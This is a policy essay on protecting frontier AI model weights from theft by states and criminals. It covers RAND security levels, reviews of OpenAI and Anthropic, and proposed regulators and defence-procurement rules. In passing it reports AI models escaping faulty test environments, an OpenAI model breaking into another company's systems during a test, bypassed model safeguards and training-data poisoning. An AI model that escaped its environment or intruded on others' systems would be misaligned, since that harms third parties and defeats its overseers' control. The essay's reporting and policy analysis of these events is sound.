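Many people support the premise about money, including Mitch et al. and Nevo. Nevo points out that businesses increasingly rely on AI for their own defence. The share of companies with AI-powered security systems rose from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024. Tampering with a model inside such a product would harm the product's customers as well as the developer.

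This can happen even at a well-funded, well-run company. Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft would cost Larkfield $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. For $1 billion a year, Larkfield could cut the annual chance of theft from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. The protection would save Larkfield an average of $400 million a year, leaving it $600 million worse off, and would save everyone else $4 billion. Larkfield will probably decline to buy it, and its directors may then sincerely say that a private company cannot stop states. A subsidy of a little over $600 million a year would make the protection worth buying for Larkfield.

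AI companies could afford to spend a good deal on security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the OpenAI Foundation, the philanthropic body that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has committed an initial $25 billion to good causes, and that some 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. It concludes that the companies and the people around them should put some of this money into security research.

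AI companies have already started on SL4. Anthropic's rule that staff devices run only pre-approved software is an SL4 measure. According to the essay, the company's limit on outgoing data would also be one if hardware rather than the network enforced it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much of SL4 but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was feasible in the near term. In February, Anthropic cited a lack of investment as its reason for not stopping state attackers, which suggests it did not think stopping them was impossible.

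The essay also proposes easing the burden by starting with the riskiest models that developers use only internally, such as versions without safeguards, and protecting those against OC4 attackers. No customers would lose access, and developers could learn how much SL4 slows people down before imposing it on everyone.

Further evidence that companies could do more comes from their mistakes, which have led to breaches and leaks that did not require an intelligence service. In April 2026, on the day of the limited release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reached the model through access the company had given a contractor. The month before, a badly configured publishing system had revealed information about the same model. Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of one of its products.

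Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that standards several years old would have prevented recent failures in which AI models escaped faulty test environments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly says in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) that long-standing best practices already cover the kinds of breach in the news. It asks legislators to base any rules on those practices in *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026).

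These critics are right that companies have neglected inexpensive security measures, but those measures only stop attackers with few resources. A developer that followed every established practice would comfortably meet SL2 and part of SL3. It would still have to accept slower research to reach SL4, and for SL5 it would still lack a government's intelligence and a realistic test of its defenses.

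### The ratings of December 2026

A *Financial Times* story of 4 December, widely covered online, described OpenAI and Anthropic as highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers because the reviews had placed both at or just below RAND's third level. Faisal says Reuters could not verify the story.

Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied the security of both OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what is needed against a state such as China. She said they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can reach, and that these measures could slow model development (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She also wants the government to give companies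 classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

Neuberger stressed the companies' own failings, contrasting what they say about the dangers of AI with what they spend on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more", which makes sense only if they are able to do more than they have done. Rosen's remedy includes measures that companies can take themselves, as well as classified assessments, which are beyond a company's power.

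Neuberger is also among the experts RAND thanked for contributing to its 2024 report. She knows the scale well, but her comments aren't an independent check on it.

Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems, which is a serious limitation. Outside reviewers cannot observe much of what the SL3 benchmark covers, such as how many people can reach the weights, whether the company has two independent layers of security, and how well it detects insider threats. They can read published reports, interview current and former staff, and look for exposed systems, but they have to guess at the rest.

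The objection doesn't show that the rating is too low, though. An outside rater could miss controls that would raise the rating, but also flaws that would lower it, such as a forgotten copy of the weights. Anthropic knows which of these is more common on its own network, and it could resolve some of the doubt by letting an outside reviewer inspect it.

Other estimates are close to the reported one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers at roughly SL3 earlier in 2026, and the former Anthropic employee's talk put most of them at SL2 to SL3. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders at some leading developers and found weak defences against espionage there. This agreement gives the estimates some support, but they may have relied on the same public documents and the same employees who were willing to talk, so it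 is weaker evidence than several separate inspections would be.

A single number for a whole company also hides differences between its systems. RAND defines its levels for a system, and one company may run many systems with very different protection. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the FT story rated the companies but warned about their AI systems. Anthropic could have an isolated cluster that deserves a 4 and a badly managed supplier that deserves a 2, and a thief would target the supplier if it held the weights.

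"At or just below" level 3 is vague as well. It could mean that a company lacks a few items on RAND's list, or that the reviewer doubts the company would stop a criminal gang. The second would be much worse, because a company that can't stop criminals can't stop China either. It is unclear from the published accounts which the reviewer meant, or whether the two companies scored the same.

The rating is still useful evidence about dependence on government. SL3 requires no government help, so a company that hasn't reached it can't blame the lack of such help. But the dispute about SL4 is over how far companies could get by themselves if they tried harder. The rating doesn't show this, because a company at SL3 may have reached its limit or stopped short of it.

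### Forms of partnership

Under most proposals, the government would provide what companies can't buy, and companies would keep control of their own security. *After Mythos*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that the NSA's AI Security Center extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and the data centres that hold their weights, to help detect and analyse threats. Companies could choose whether to join. The paper also suggests that agencies and companies run a small pilot of secure inference (running finished models on a protected system) to find out what advanced security costs. The pilot would be especially valuable because much of the argument about SL4 depends on its cost, and nobody has published a figure.

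The Hoover Institution (2024) outlined a broader public-private partnership. Its agenda includes security standards and the defence of data centres and networks, along with electric power, land permits and access to training data. Offering these benefits could make companies more willing to invest in security, but companies could also take the benefits and delay the security work.

Nevo's sprint would involve the most government help, including government-owned data centres and regular attacks by intelligence agencies. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the head of the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence and the president's science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber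 threats. The request suggests they didn't think the administration had one.

Some AI companies already cooperate with governments. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute access to models, training data and the filters that block misuse. The researchers mainly test how well the models resist people trying to abuse them. This work is valuable, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't make it harder to copy.

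A second channel carries warnings from the companies to the government. The Korea Times' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in how data is protected* (2026) reported that in recent months the two companies told US officials their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December, quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Their AI Models Found Weaknesses in Internet Encryption* (2026), the companies said they had "tightened security around our most capable models", but didn't say how or against whom. The episode shows that they can share very sensitive information with the government quickly when both sides want to. The discovery gives foreign intelligence services another reason to want the models.

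Anthropic has had other government ties, including a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department and work with national nuclear laboratories, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Through these ties, the company supplies AI to the government. Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner with Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) calls for developers to do more for the government by helping to protect existing systems from AI-assisted hackers. None of these arrangements involves an intelligence agency guarding the model weights, though a company that already deals with the Pentagon may find it easier to ask for that protection.

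### What companies would give up

The main objection to closer partnership is that agencies brought in to help may end up supervising the companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a US executive order that gives the government a preview of certain models before any other trusted partner. The threshold for which models count is classified, and RUSI puts quotation marks around "voluntary" when it describes the preview. RUSI also regards an export control directive as a sign of how tightly the US government can control an AI company.

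A related worry is that the government could delay models. According to a news report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*, the White House was using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models, even as a departing adviser insisted that President Trump would never set up a formal licensing regime. A company might reasonably wonder whether an agency that permanently monitored its network would look only for Chinese hackers.

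RAND's analysis assumes that the thief is foreign, and it warns that a company's weights are significantly harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. For such a company, government help could itself be a route to theft. Even an honest partner adds risk. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, from Compare the Cloud, describes research on outside testers, whose access to models can give state-sponsored hackers a way in.

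What a company gives up varies a lot with the kind of government help. An agency can brief Larkfield about a foreign spy without seeing any of Larkfield's systems. It needs the engineers' names and consent to vet ten of them, and deep access to test the defences or watch the network. A government-owned data centre would hold the weights. Threat intelligence is a sensible place to start, because it requires the company to give up the least and is the help the company is least able to replace. Official attack tests would reduce the company's independence more, but without them neither it nor the government would have much idea whether the other help had worked.

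## Proposals for a government regulator to name the attacker

Companies can decline a government briefing or a test of their defences, but they would have to obey a regulator with the legal power to decide which attackers they must stop. People have called for regulation of frontier developers' security since 2023, but most proposals don't specify an attacker.

### The calls of 2023

In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a list of 12 tentative ideas for US policy. The fifth was to require especially strict information security for frontier models, starting during training and covering computers, buildings and staff. He didn't specify which attackers the security had to stop.

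A proposal from a summer fellowship that year built on his idea. It called for a common standard strong enough to withstand persistent attackers with roughly a state's resources. But the standard would be a set of practices borrowed from industries like aviation and nuclear power, such as requiring two people to approve a sensitive action. A company that adopted the practices would comply, whether or not they would stop such an attacker. Companies would regulate themselves at first. The government would take over enforcement by 2030, because any company could gain an advantage by spending less on security than its rivals.

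### What happened in other industries

Mitch and colleagues at RAND have since made the most detailed proposal for a regulator. They began with existing sets of US security rules for private organisations. They count seven, but their overview lists eight, which cover nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services sold to federal agencies, and two kinds of sensitive government information held by contractors. In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, using RAND's security levels to guide the discussion. Few of the 17 worked for AI developers at the time.

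Their four elements of a working regime are a capable authority, requirements, verification and enforcement, and the case studies show how often one is missing. The electricity industry ran its own voluntary standards for decades, and some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made standards enforceable only in 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The chemical programme had legal force, but Congress let its authority expire in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce it.

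Some regulators had authority but too few staff. The office that polices health records lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while breaches and complaints rose substantially. The programme that approves cloud services, FedRAMP, fell so far behind that some agencies used services it hadn't approved. Verification failed in the payment card industry, where some of the scanning tools used to certify companies missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses got certificates.

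Mitch and colleagues found little public data on how secure the regulated organisations were, so they drew no firm conclusions about which rules work best against attackers. Their evidence is mostly about how to get companies to comply, which leaves a serious gap for a rule meant to stop attackers.

### SAFE-AI

Their strictest model is a hypothetical regime called SAFE-AI. Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute. CAISI is now a Commerce Department office that tests AI models by voluntary agreement. The president would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate approval, to make major policy and enforcement decisions.

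The regulator would assign each developer to a tier based on how much computation it used to train its model, measured in floating point operations, which are single calculations with decimal numbers.

| Tier | Operations used in training | What the developer must do | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10²⁶ | Meet baseline controls and outcome standards against states; file a security plan | Regular audits, continuous reporting, government attack tests |
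| 2 (medium risk) | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Meet baseline controls; file a security plan | Yearly audit |
| 3 (low risk) | Less than 10²³ | Register the model; meet baseline controls | Self-certification |

Suppose Larkfield trains its model on 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second. After 100 days, it has used about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it in Tier 2. With 30,000 chips, it would just reach Tier 1 in the same time and would have to defend itself against states.

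Computation is a crude measure of danger, but Larkfield knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training. The regulator can therefore require strong security before there is a model to steal, whereas it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. However, training methods keep improving. If a later developer gets the same abilities from a third of the computation, its model could fall into Tier 2, and the developer would not have to stop attacks by states even though the model would be just as useful to a thief. The board could lower the threshold if it noticed the change in time.

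#### Which attacker SAFE-AI names

SAFE-AI combines a baseline requirement with one defined by the attacker that developers must stop. Every developer would have to implement a list of controls, which the regulator would base on NIST technical standards once those exist. Tier 1 developers would also have to achieve certain outcomes by whatever means they chose. Mitch and colleagues give the example of preventing "sophisticated nation-state actors" from reaching, copying or altering the model weights.

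The example standard names an attacker imprecisely, because a sophisticated state can run both routine operations and top-priority ones, which can have a hundred times the budget. According to the report's notes, the outcome standards would generally aim for security in line with RAND's SL3 and SL4, so Larkfield would not have to stop a state that had made it one of its top priorities. Read literally, the example standard does require this, so a regulator that adopted the wording without the notes would be requiring something that RAND thought impossible in 2024.

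The notes also create a problem in the bottom tier, Tier 3. They suggest that the baseline controls, which apply in every tier, could align with SL3. Tier 3 has no lower limit, so it includes any general-purpose model that takes less than about a month to train on a hundred chips. A university spin-off could have to certify that it had controls that OpenAI and Anthropic may not fully have, according to the reported reviews of December 2026. Mitch and colleagues surely didn't intend this, since they stress that duties should be proportionate to risk. A lighter baseline for Tier 3 would fix the problem.

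#### Inspections and attack tests

Inspectors would visit sites, interview engineers and executives, observe staff training and incident response, and compare what they found with the developer's security plan. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and summarize lesser ones each quarter, with figures such as the time taken to detect an intrusion. Employees could report violations to the regulator in confidence.

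Inspections would answer Anthropic's complaint that the assessors in the December reviews had no access to its internal systems. An inspector could count the engineers at Larkfield who can read the weights and ask why eighty had that access. The inspector would still need to judge whether the plan would stop a state. SAFE-AI relies on attack tests by the NSA or by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, for that judgment.

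Government testers can take longer than the firms a company can hire, and some work from classified intelligence about how particular states operate. Mitch and colleagues describe a CISA team that spent eight months attacking a federal agency as a state would, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Eight months is short of a full OC4 operation, which RAND puts at up to 100 people for a year, but it is much closer than any commercial test.

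The regulator would use the results to recommend improvements. Mitch and colleagues don't specify whether a successful break-in would itself put the developer in breach. Under an outcome standard it arguably should, because the NSA would have shown that a state could get in. But developers would then have a strong incentive to restrict the testers and dispute the findings, and a test works better when the company wants to know the results. A regulator could avoid this by penalising a company only for failing to fix what the testers found.

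#### Penalties

SAFE-AI mostly takes that approach. A developer that failed an audit would first get a corrective plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, it would face fines ranging from $100,000 for gaps in documentation to $10 million or more for systemic failures, plus, for example, $5 million for each further day. The regulator could also name the company publicly, and for severe or repeated violations it could halt the training or release of frontier models.

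To protect smaller developers from ruinous fines, Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total fine at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. The cap would make the daily fines a much weaker deterrent. If Larkfield had annual revenue of $1 billion, it would reach its $20 million cap after two days. It would still lose money by buying anti-theft measures that cost $600 million a year more than they saved. At 2 per cent, the fine could exceed $600 million only for a company with annual revenue above $30 billion.

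The power to halt training matters far more than the fines. A regulator would also find it the hardest power to use, since a halt could make a leading developer lose its position. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries seldom punish anyone and mostly rely on getting problems fixed. The nuclear regulator can suspend a plant's licence, but nuclear operators are not racing each other to build a new kind of reactor every few months.

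### The alternatives to SAFE-AI

Mitch and colleagues describe three other approaches and don't recommend any of the four. They think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers believe frontier AI is.

| Approach | Attacker named | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI: a regulator created by law | "Sophisticated nation-state actors" for Tier 1 | High | High | High |
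| SecureAI: a condition of selling to federal agencies | Those of RAND's SL1 to SL5, depending on use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO: certification by an industry consortium | None | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration with government | None | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings in the last three columns are RAND's judgements about incentives, not measurements. They aren't entirely consistent, because RAND calls the consortium's burden moderate in a later chapter.

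SecureAI would need no new law. The White House budget office would issue a policy, and procurement rules would then require developers to get approval before agencies could use their models. FedRAMP would run the scheme through a new AI office. Developers would choose an accredited assessor to test their security and would have to renew their approval after a set period, such as two years.

The required level would depend on the government's data. A model would need the equivalent of SL1 to SL3 to handle personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data, and SL5 for intelligence analysis or military decisions. SecureAI therefore specifies attackers more precisely than SAFE-AI does, and its top tier is one level higher. RAND rates SecureAI's overall security lower because a developer could avoid the strict requirements by not selling to the government, or by selling only for uses with low security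 requirements.

The top tier also has two problems. No developer can meet SL5 yet, so an official who applied the requirement strictly could not have approved any model for intelligence work. And RAND's measures are designed to prevent theft, so they wouldn't necessarily stop enemies from tampering with a model that the government relies on, which is SecureAI's main purpose.

In the industry scheme, FASSO, developers would write common standards, hire accredited auditors and publish a register of certified models. Companies that joined would have to accept FASSO's rulings and could lose their certificates if they broke the rules. Developers know which measures work and might follow rules more willingly if they had written them. But they would also be deciding how strict the standards are. Mitch and colleagues think the standards would probably be lenient, because strict ones would put companies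 off joining. They add that the industry-run schemes for electricity and payment cards both depend on powers that come from government.

Under the collaborative approach, each company would set its own standard and the government would offer help, such as threat intelligence, attack tests and staff vetting. The approach would also involve writing standards that don't exist yet. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. They found that several important measures had no detailed standard, including vetting investors, keeping four independent layers of security and monitoring how software interacts with the weights. These gaps affect the stricter approaches too, because SAFE-AI's inspectors, for example, would be unable to check a control consistently until someone had defined it.

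### The proposals of 2026

Several new proposals appeared in 2026, and they disagree about whether the attacker belongs in the requirement at all.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter Attack Surface, calls for developers to protect their riskier internal models against at least OC4 attackers. To find those models, a company would keep an inventory of every model its staff use and automatically sort it by risk. The inventory would include models built for internal research, versions with their safeguards removed for testing, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and versions that help trusted users with dangerous subjects.

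The inventory is a good idea, because developers may never test a variant they don't plan to release. A version without safeguards may not need much better protection than the public version of the same model, because someone capable of stealing the weights can probably also train the safeguards out. The case for OC4 is stronger for internal models that are more capable than any model on sale.

Under the newsletter's proposal, companies would jointly commit to this minimum in their safety frameworks, with technical and financial help from the US government. No regulator would impose it, and according to the newsletter, there is no sign that the government will compel companies to commit. Although an outsider has proposed which attacker companies should be able to stop, the companies would still have to adopt that choice and could later change it.

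Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published by Just Security on 30 November, that the US government must treat the security of frontier AI developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. If the government accepted this, it would presumably also have to decide which attackers the developers must stop.

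*After Mythos*, the IAPS playbook by Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino, mentions attackers but doesn't base a requirement on them. It warns that most frontier companies are vulnerable to "highly capable state and criminal actors" to explain why the government should act. It calls for the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to speed up technical standards for high-security AI data centres, but it doesn't say which of those actors a data centre built to the standards should be able to stop, so whoever writes the standards will have to decide.

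*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, proposes grading models by hazard instead. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control of the AI. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to buildings and models, and check that the safeguards matched the hazard and protected the model from "theft and misuse". Companies that hid serious risks of AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work could face civil liability.

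The paper does not specify an attacker. It draws on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories, which mostly sort hazards by how much harm a release could do. That works well for accidents, but thieves look for ways around new safeguards. The nuclear industry therefore uses a design basis threat as well as hazard categories, while the paper adopts only the categories.

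A full rule needs both kinds of scale, because the hazard level determines how much a theft would matter and the attacker determines how good the defence must be. Google DeepMind's framework already links them by assigning one of RAND's security levels to each dangerous capability. Without that link, examiners would have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate protection from theft, and teams at different companies might decide differently. Permanent examiners would still see far more than an annual auditor does, so the paper may be stronger on who should check a company's security than on which attackers the company must stop.

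### What companies have asked for

The leading developers have asked the government for standards and help. In March 2025, according to Mitch and colleagues, Anthropic urged it to develop security standards for AI, including standards for confidential computing. Anthropic also asked for quicker security clearances for people in the industry, and for regular classified and unclassified channels between developers and the intelligence agencies. These requests fit the collaborative approach better than SAFE-AI, because a standard gives companies something to follow without creating an inspector who can stop a training run.

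*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". That aim is much broader than preventing theft, and a developer could support it without wanting a regulator to set its security level.

### Congress

Congress has become more willing to regulate frontier AI, but it is more concerned with what models might do than with stolen weights. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a general standard, like the "reasonable" protection in Larkfield's case, so a court would have to decide which thieves a careful company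 would have stopped.

Senator Cantwell published six principles in October. She intended them to guide both legislation and executive action, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, as Stiffler (2026) reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.

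Three bills under consideration in early December would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, where RAND had also proposed putting one. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, which is separate from RAND's SAFE-AI proposal, the strongest. The bill would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

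Hashim and colleagues describe the bills in terms of dangerous models and mention no class of thief. The power to block a release does little to prevent theft, because a spy can copy a model that the company never releases. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing this because its tests would apply before internal use. A regulator with the power to set standards could also name an attacker in them later. But most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. It was the only bipartisan bill of the three, with just one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

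Congress had already put attackers into law for military suppliers, in section 1513 of a 2025 defence act, which refers to "highly capable" ones.

### The administration

President Trump's administration opposed licensing at the start of 2026, but by the end of the year it had introduced something that critics call licensing. His executive order of June 2026 invited developers to show their most capable models to national security agencies, but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). That month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways to bypass their safeguards. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls this the first use of US export controls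 directly on model weights.

In July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, Trump said he was considering tighter controls but didn't want to fall behind China (Sinkewicz 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). By October the administration had a framework for reviewing models but had not published it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. They also don't know whether it names an attacker. A government can have good reasons to keep a threat profile secret, but it is harder to justify hiding which models the rules apply to.

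The White House also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in October. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if companies collaborate with the government and others. According to Hashim and colleagues, the task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors will need a standard to audit against, and for theft the obvious candidates are the companies' own frameworks, several of which name no attacker.

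### Cost, small firms and the regulator's staff

The most common objection to a regulator is that strict security would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Mitch and colleagues take this seriously and expect SAFE-AI to impose the highest costs of their four approaches. But weak security also helps a Chinese developer that can steal an American model instead of paying to train one. Judging the objection requires comparing the months a developer would lose to security with the months a thief would gain from stealing its weights, and nobody has published a good estimate of either.

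A rule for all domestic developers also weakens Anthropic's argument against slowing down alone, because they would all have the same duty. The argument still applies to foreign developers.

Some opponents object to having many regulators. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that a patchwork of rules is costly and self-defeating. He thinks a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, provided it replaces state laws. The three December bills don't meet this condition because they wouldn't override stronger state laws. A patchwork could be especially awkward for security, because a company has one set of weights and can't protect it only from criminals in one state and also from spies in another. In practice, the company would have to meet the strictest rule.

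Small firms have more reason than large ones to worry about security rules. Many defence contractors, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, told earlier researchers that such rules were a significant barrier to government work, and some gave up on that work. Small health care providers struggled even to complete the required risk assessments. The usual remedies are to scale the duties to the risk and to offer free advice and training, as the government has done for contractors. Scaling should work better for AI than it did for health care, because training a frontier model is so expensive that few small firms will do it. Those that do will have a model that a state might want to steal, so they could face the same attackers as large firms.

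The hardest of these objections to answer is that the regulator might not be able to do its job. Mitch and colleagues concede that the government may lack the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving field. They reply that there are only a few frontier developers, so a small team could get to know each one well. The health records office, by comparison, oversees more than a million organisations with a few dozen investigators. IAPS wants Congress to give CAISI a basis in law and at least $84 million a year.

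That money would pay for plenty of inspectors, but attack tests would be harder to staff. The government would need up to 500 skilled people and, on RAND's figures, as much as $50 million to mount a full OC4 operation against each of five developers every year. The money is available, but the people already work for the NSA, for other agencies with their own targets, or for the companies they would be testing.

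## The US defence procurement law of 2025 and its "highly capable" attackers

The US government can set security rules for companies that sell to it by writing them into its contracts, without creating a new regulator. Congress took this approach for military AI in December 2025. Before then, the main federal duty on developers was only to describe their security to the government, and that duty had already lapsed.

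The earlier duty came from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that RAND later used for the top tier of SAFE-AI. Companies had to report the physical and cybersecurity protections they used to assure the integrity of training "against sophisticated threats". They also had to report how they protected the model weights, but that requirement didn't mention attackers. The order's only reference to sophisticated attackers therefore concerned sabotage during training, and it didn't define "sophisticated". A company with weak security could comply by reporting it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

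### Who is "highly capable"

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set military policy. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI systems the department acquires.

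The framework must cover insider threats, supply chains, tampering, theft, accidental exposure, staff training and continuous monitoring. Protection must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of someone stealing the system or tampering with it. The Pentagon therefore has to consider the harm a theft would do to the whole country, which a company deciding for itself would mostly ignore.

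The heading "Highly capable cyber threat actors" applies "highly capable" to attackers, but the paragraph under it applies the phrase to AI systems. The framework must prioritise the most capable systems, meaning those likely to be "of highest interest to cyber threat actors", which the Pentagon must identify from threat reports and its own risk assessments. This ranks systems by how much attackers want them without ranking the attackers, who could be anyone from a teenager to a foreign intelligence service. American courts may use a heading to help interpret an unclear passage, but a heading can't add a duty that the passage leaves out.

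The next paragraph requires security that mitigates the risks from the threat actors "described" in the previous one, which gives little detail about them. This most naturally means anyone interested in the most capable systems. That must include the leading states, but they run both routine operations (OC4 in RAND's terms) and top-priority ones (OC5), and the law doesn't specify which kind the security must address.

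Under the law, the framework's most stringent requirements must provide protection "similar" to that of national security systems, the government computer systems used for intelligence, military command and related work. This standard is more concrete than the language about attackers, because officials already have rules for such systems and inspectors who know them. But the category includes both top-secret intelligence networks and unclassified systems that a military mission depends on. Their protection differs greatly, and the Pentagon could claim to meet the standard by copying the rules for either.

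Another clause may weaken the framework's protection of model weights. The Pentagon must, as far as feasible, design any extra requirements to cover all of its software. It may add components for highly capable AI but doesn't have to. Measures like a physical limit on how fast data can leave a server make sense for a file of several terabytes but not for most software, so officials who want a general rule might leave them out.

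### From the framework to a contract

The Secretary must also amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook for military contracts, or take similar action, to require contractors to implement the framework's best practices. The framework alone doesn't bind any company. Lawfare expects the standards to become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. They would apply to anyone whose contract or other agreement with the department involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting the AI it acquires, so they would cover cloud companies as well as developers.

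This is a baseline requirement for the contractor. Officials have to think about attackers when they write the framework, but the contractor's duty is to follow the practices in it.

Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to build on its existing security schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Pentagon created CMMC because it could not rely on contractors to judge their own compliance. The scheme has three levels, and contractors doing more sensitive work must be assessed by an outside body or the government. A company can't win a contract without the required certificate. If it lies about its compliance, it risks triple damages under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. These sanctions work well for a list of required practices, because it is fairly easy to prove that a company falsely claimed to have followed one of them.

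The law also requires the Secretary to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. This could reverse Larkfield's earlier choice to decline protection that would leave it $600 million a year worse off but save everyone else $4 billion. If the Pentagon counted the harm to the whole country, it would find a net benefit of $3.4 billion and require the protection unless delaying Larkfield's models cost the country more than that. But nobody knows how to price a few months' delay, so an official who cares mostly about speed could justify almost any decision.

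Supporters of the law expect it to have effects beyond military contracts. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the requirements give vendors a commercial reason to build in security from the start. In *CMMC for AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it thinks the requirements may become de facto standards for the wider industry. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, welcomed the section for a different reason. In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), it worries that an outsider or insider could poison a model's training data so that the model stops doing what commanders intend.

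### What Larkfield would owe the Pentagon

Suppose Larkfield signs a contract to let military analysts use its model, and the Pentagon has finished the framework and put the model in the strictest tier. The definition of covered technology includes the weights, the source code, the training data, the software for testing whether the model is trustworthy, and details of the methods Larkfield used to develop it. Larkfield would therefore have to protect some of its algorithmic insights, which most of the companies' own frameworks hardly mention.

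It is less clear what Larkfield would have to do about the eighty engineers who can read the weights. The law's list of topics includes insider threats, but only those involving the Department of Defense's workforce, so Congress didn't specifically require the Pentagon to deal with a bribed engineer at a contractor. The Pentagon can still add rules for contractors' staff, because the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security and the list also mentions theft. Rules modelled on those for national security systems would probably require background checks and tighter access.

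The hardest question is whether the law covers every copy of Larkfield's weights. Larkfield keeps one copy on a protected server for the military and others on ordinary servers for commercial customers. Read literally, the definition covers the weights of the model the Pentagon acquired, wherever Larkfield stores them. But the law also says the requirements should be "narrowly tailored", and the framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department from using AI. An official could rely on those clauses to regulate only the military copy.

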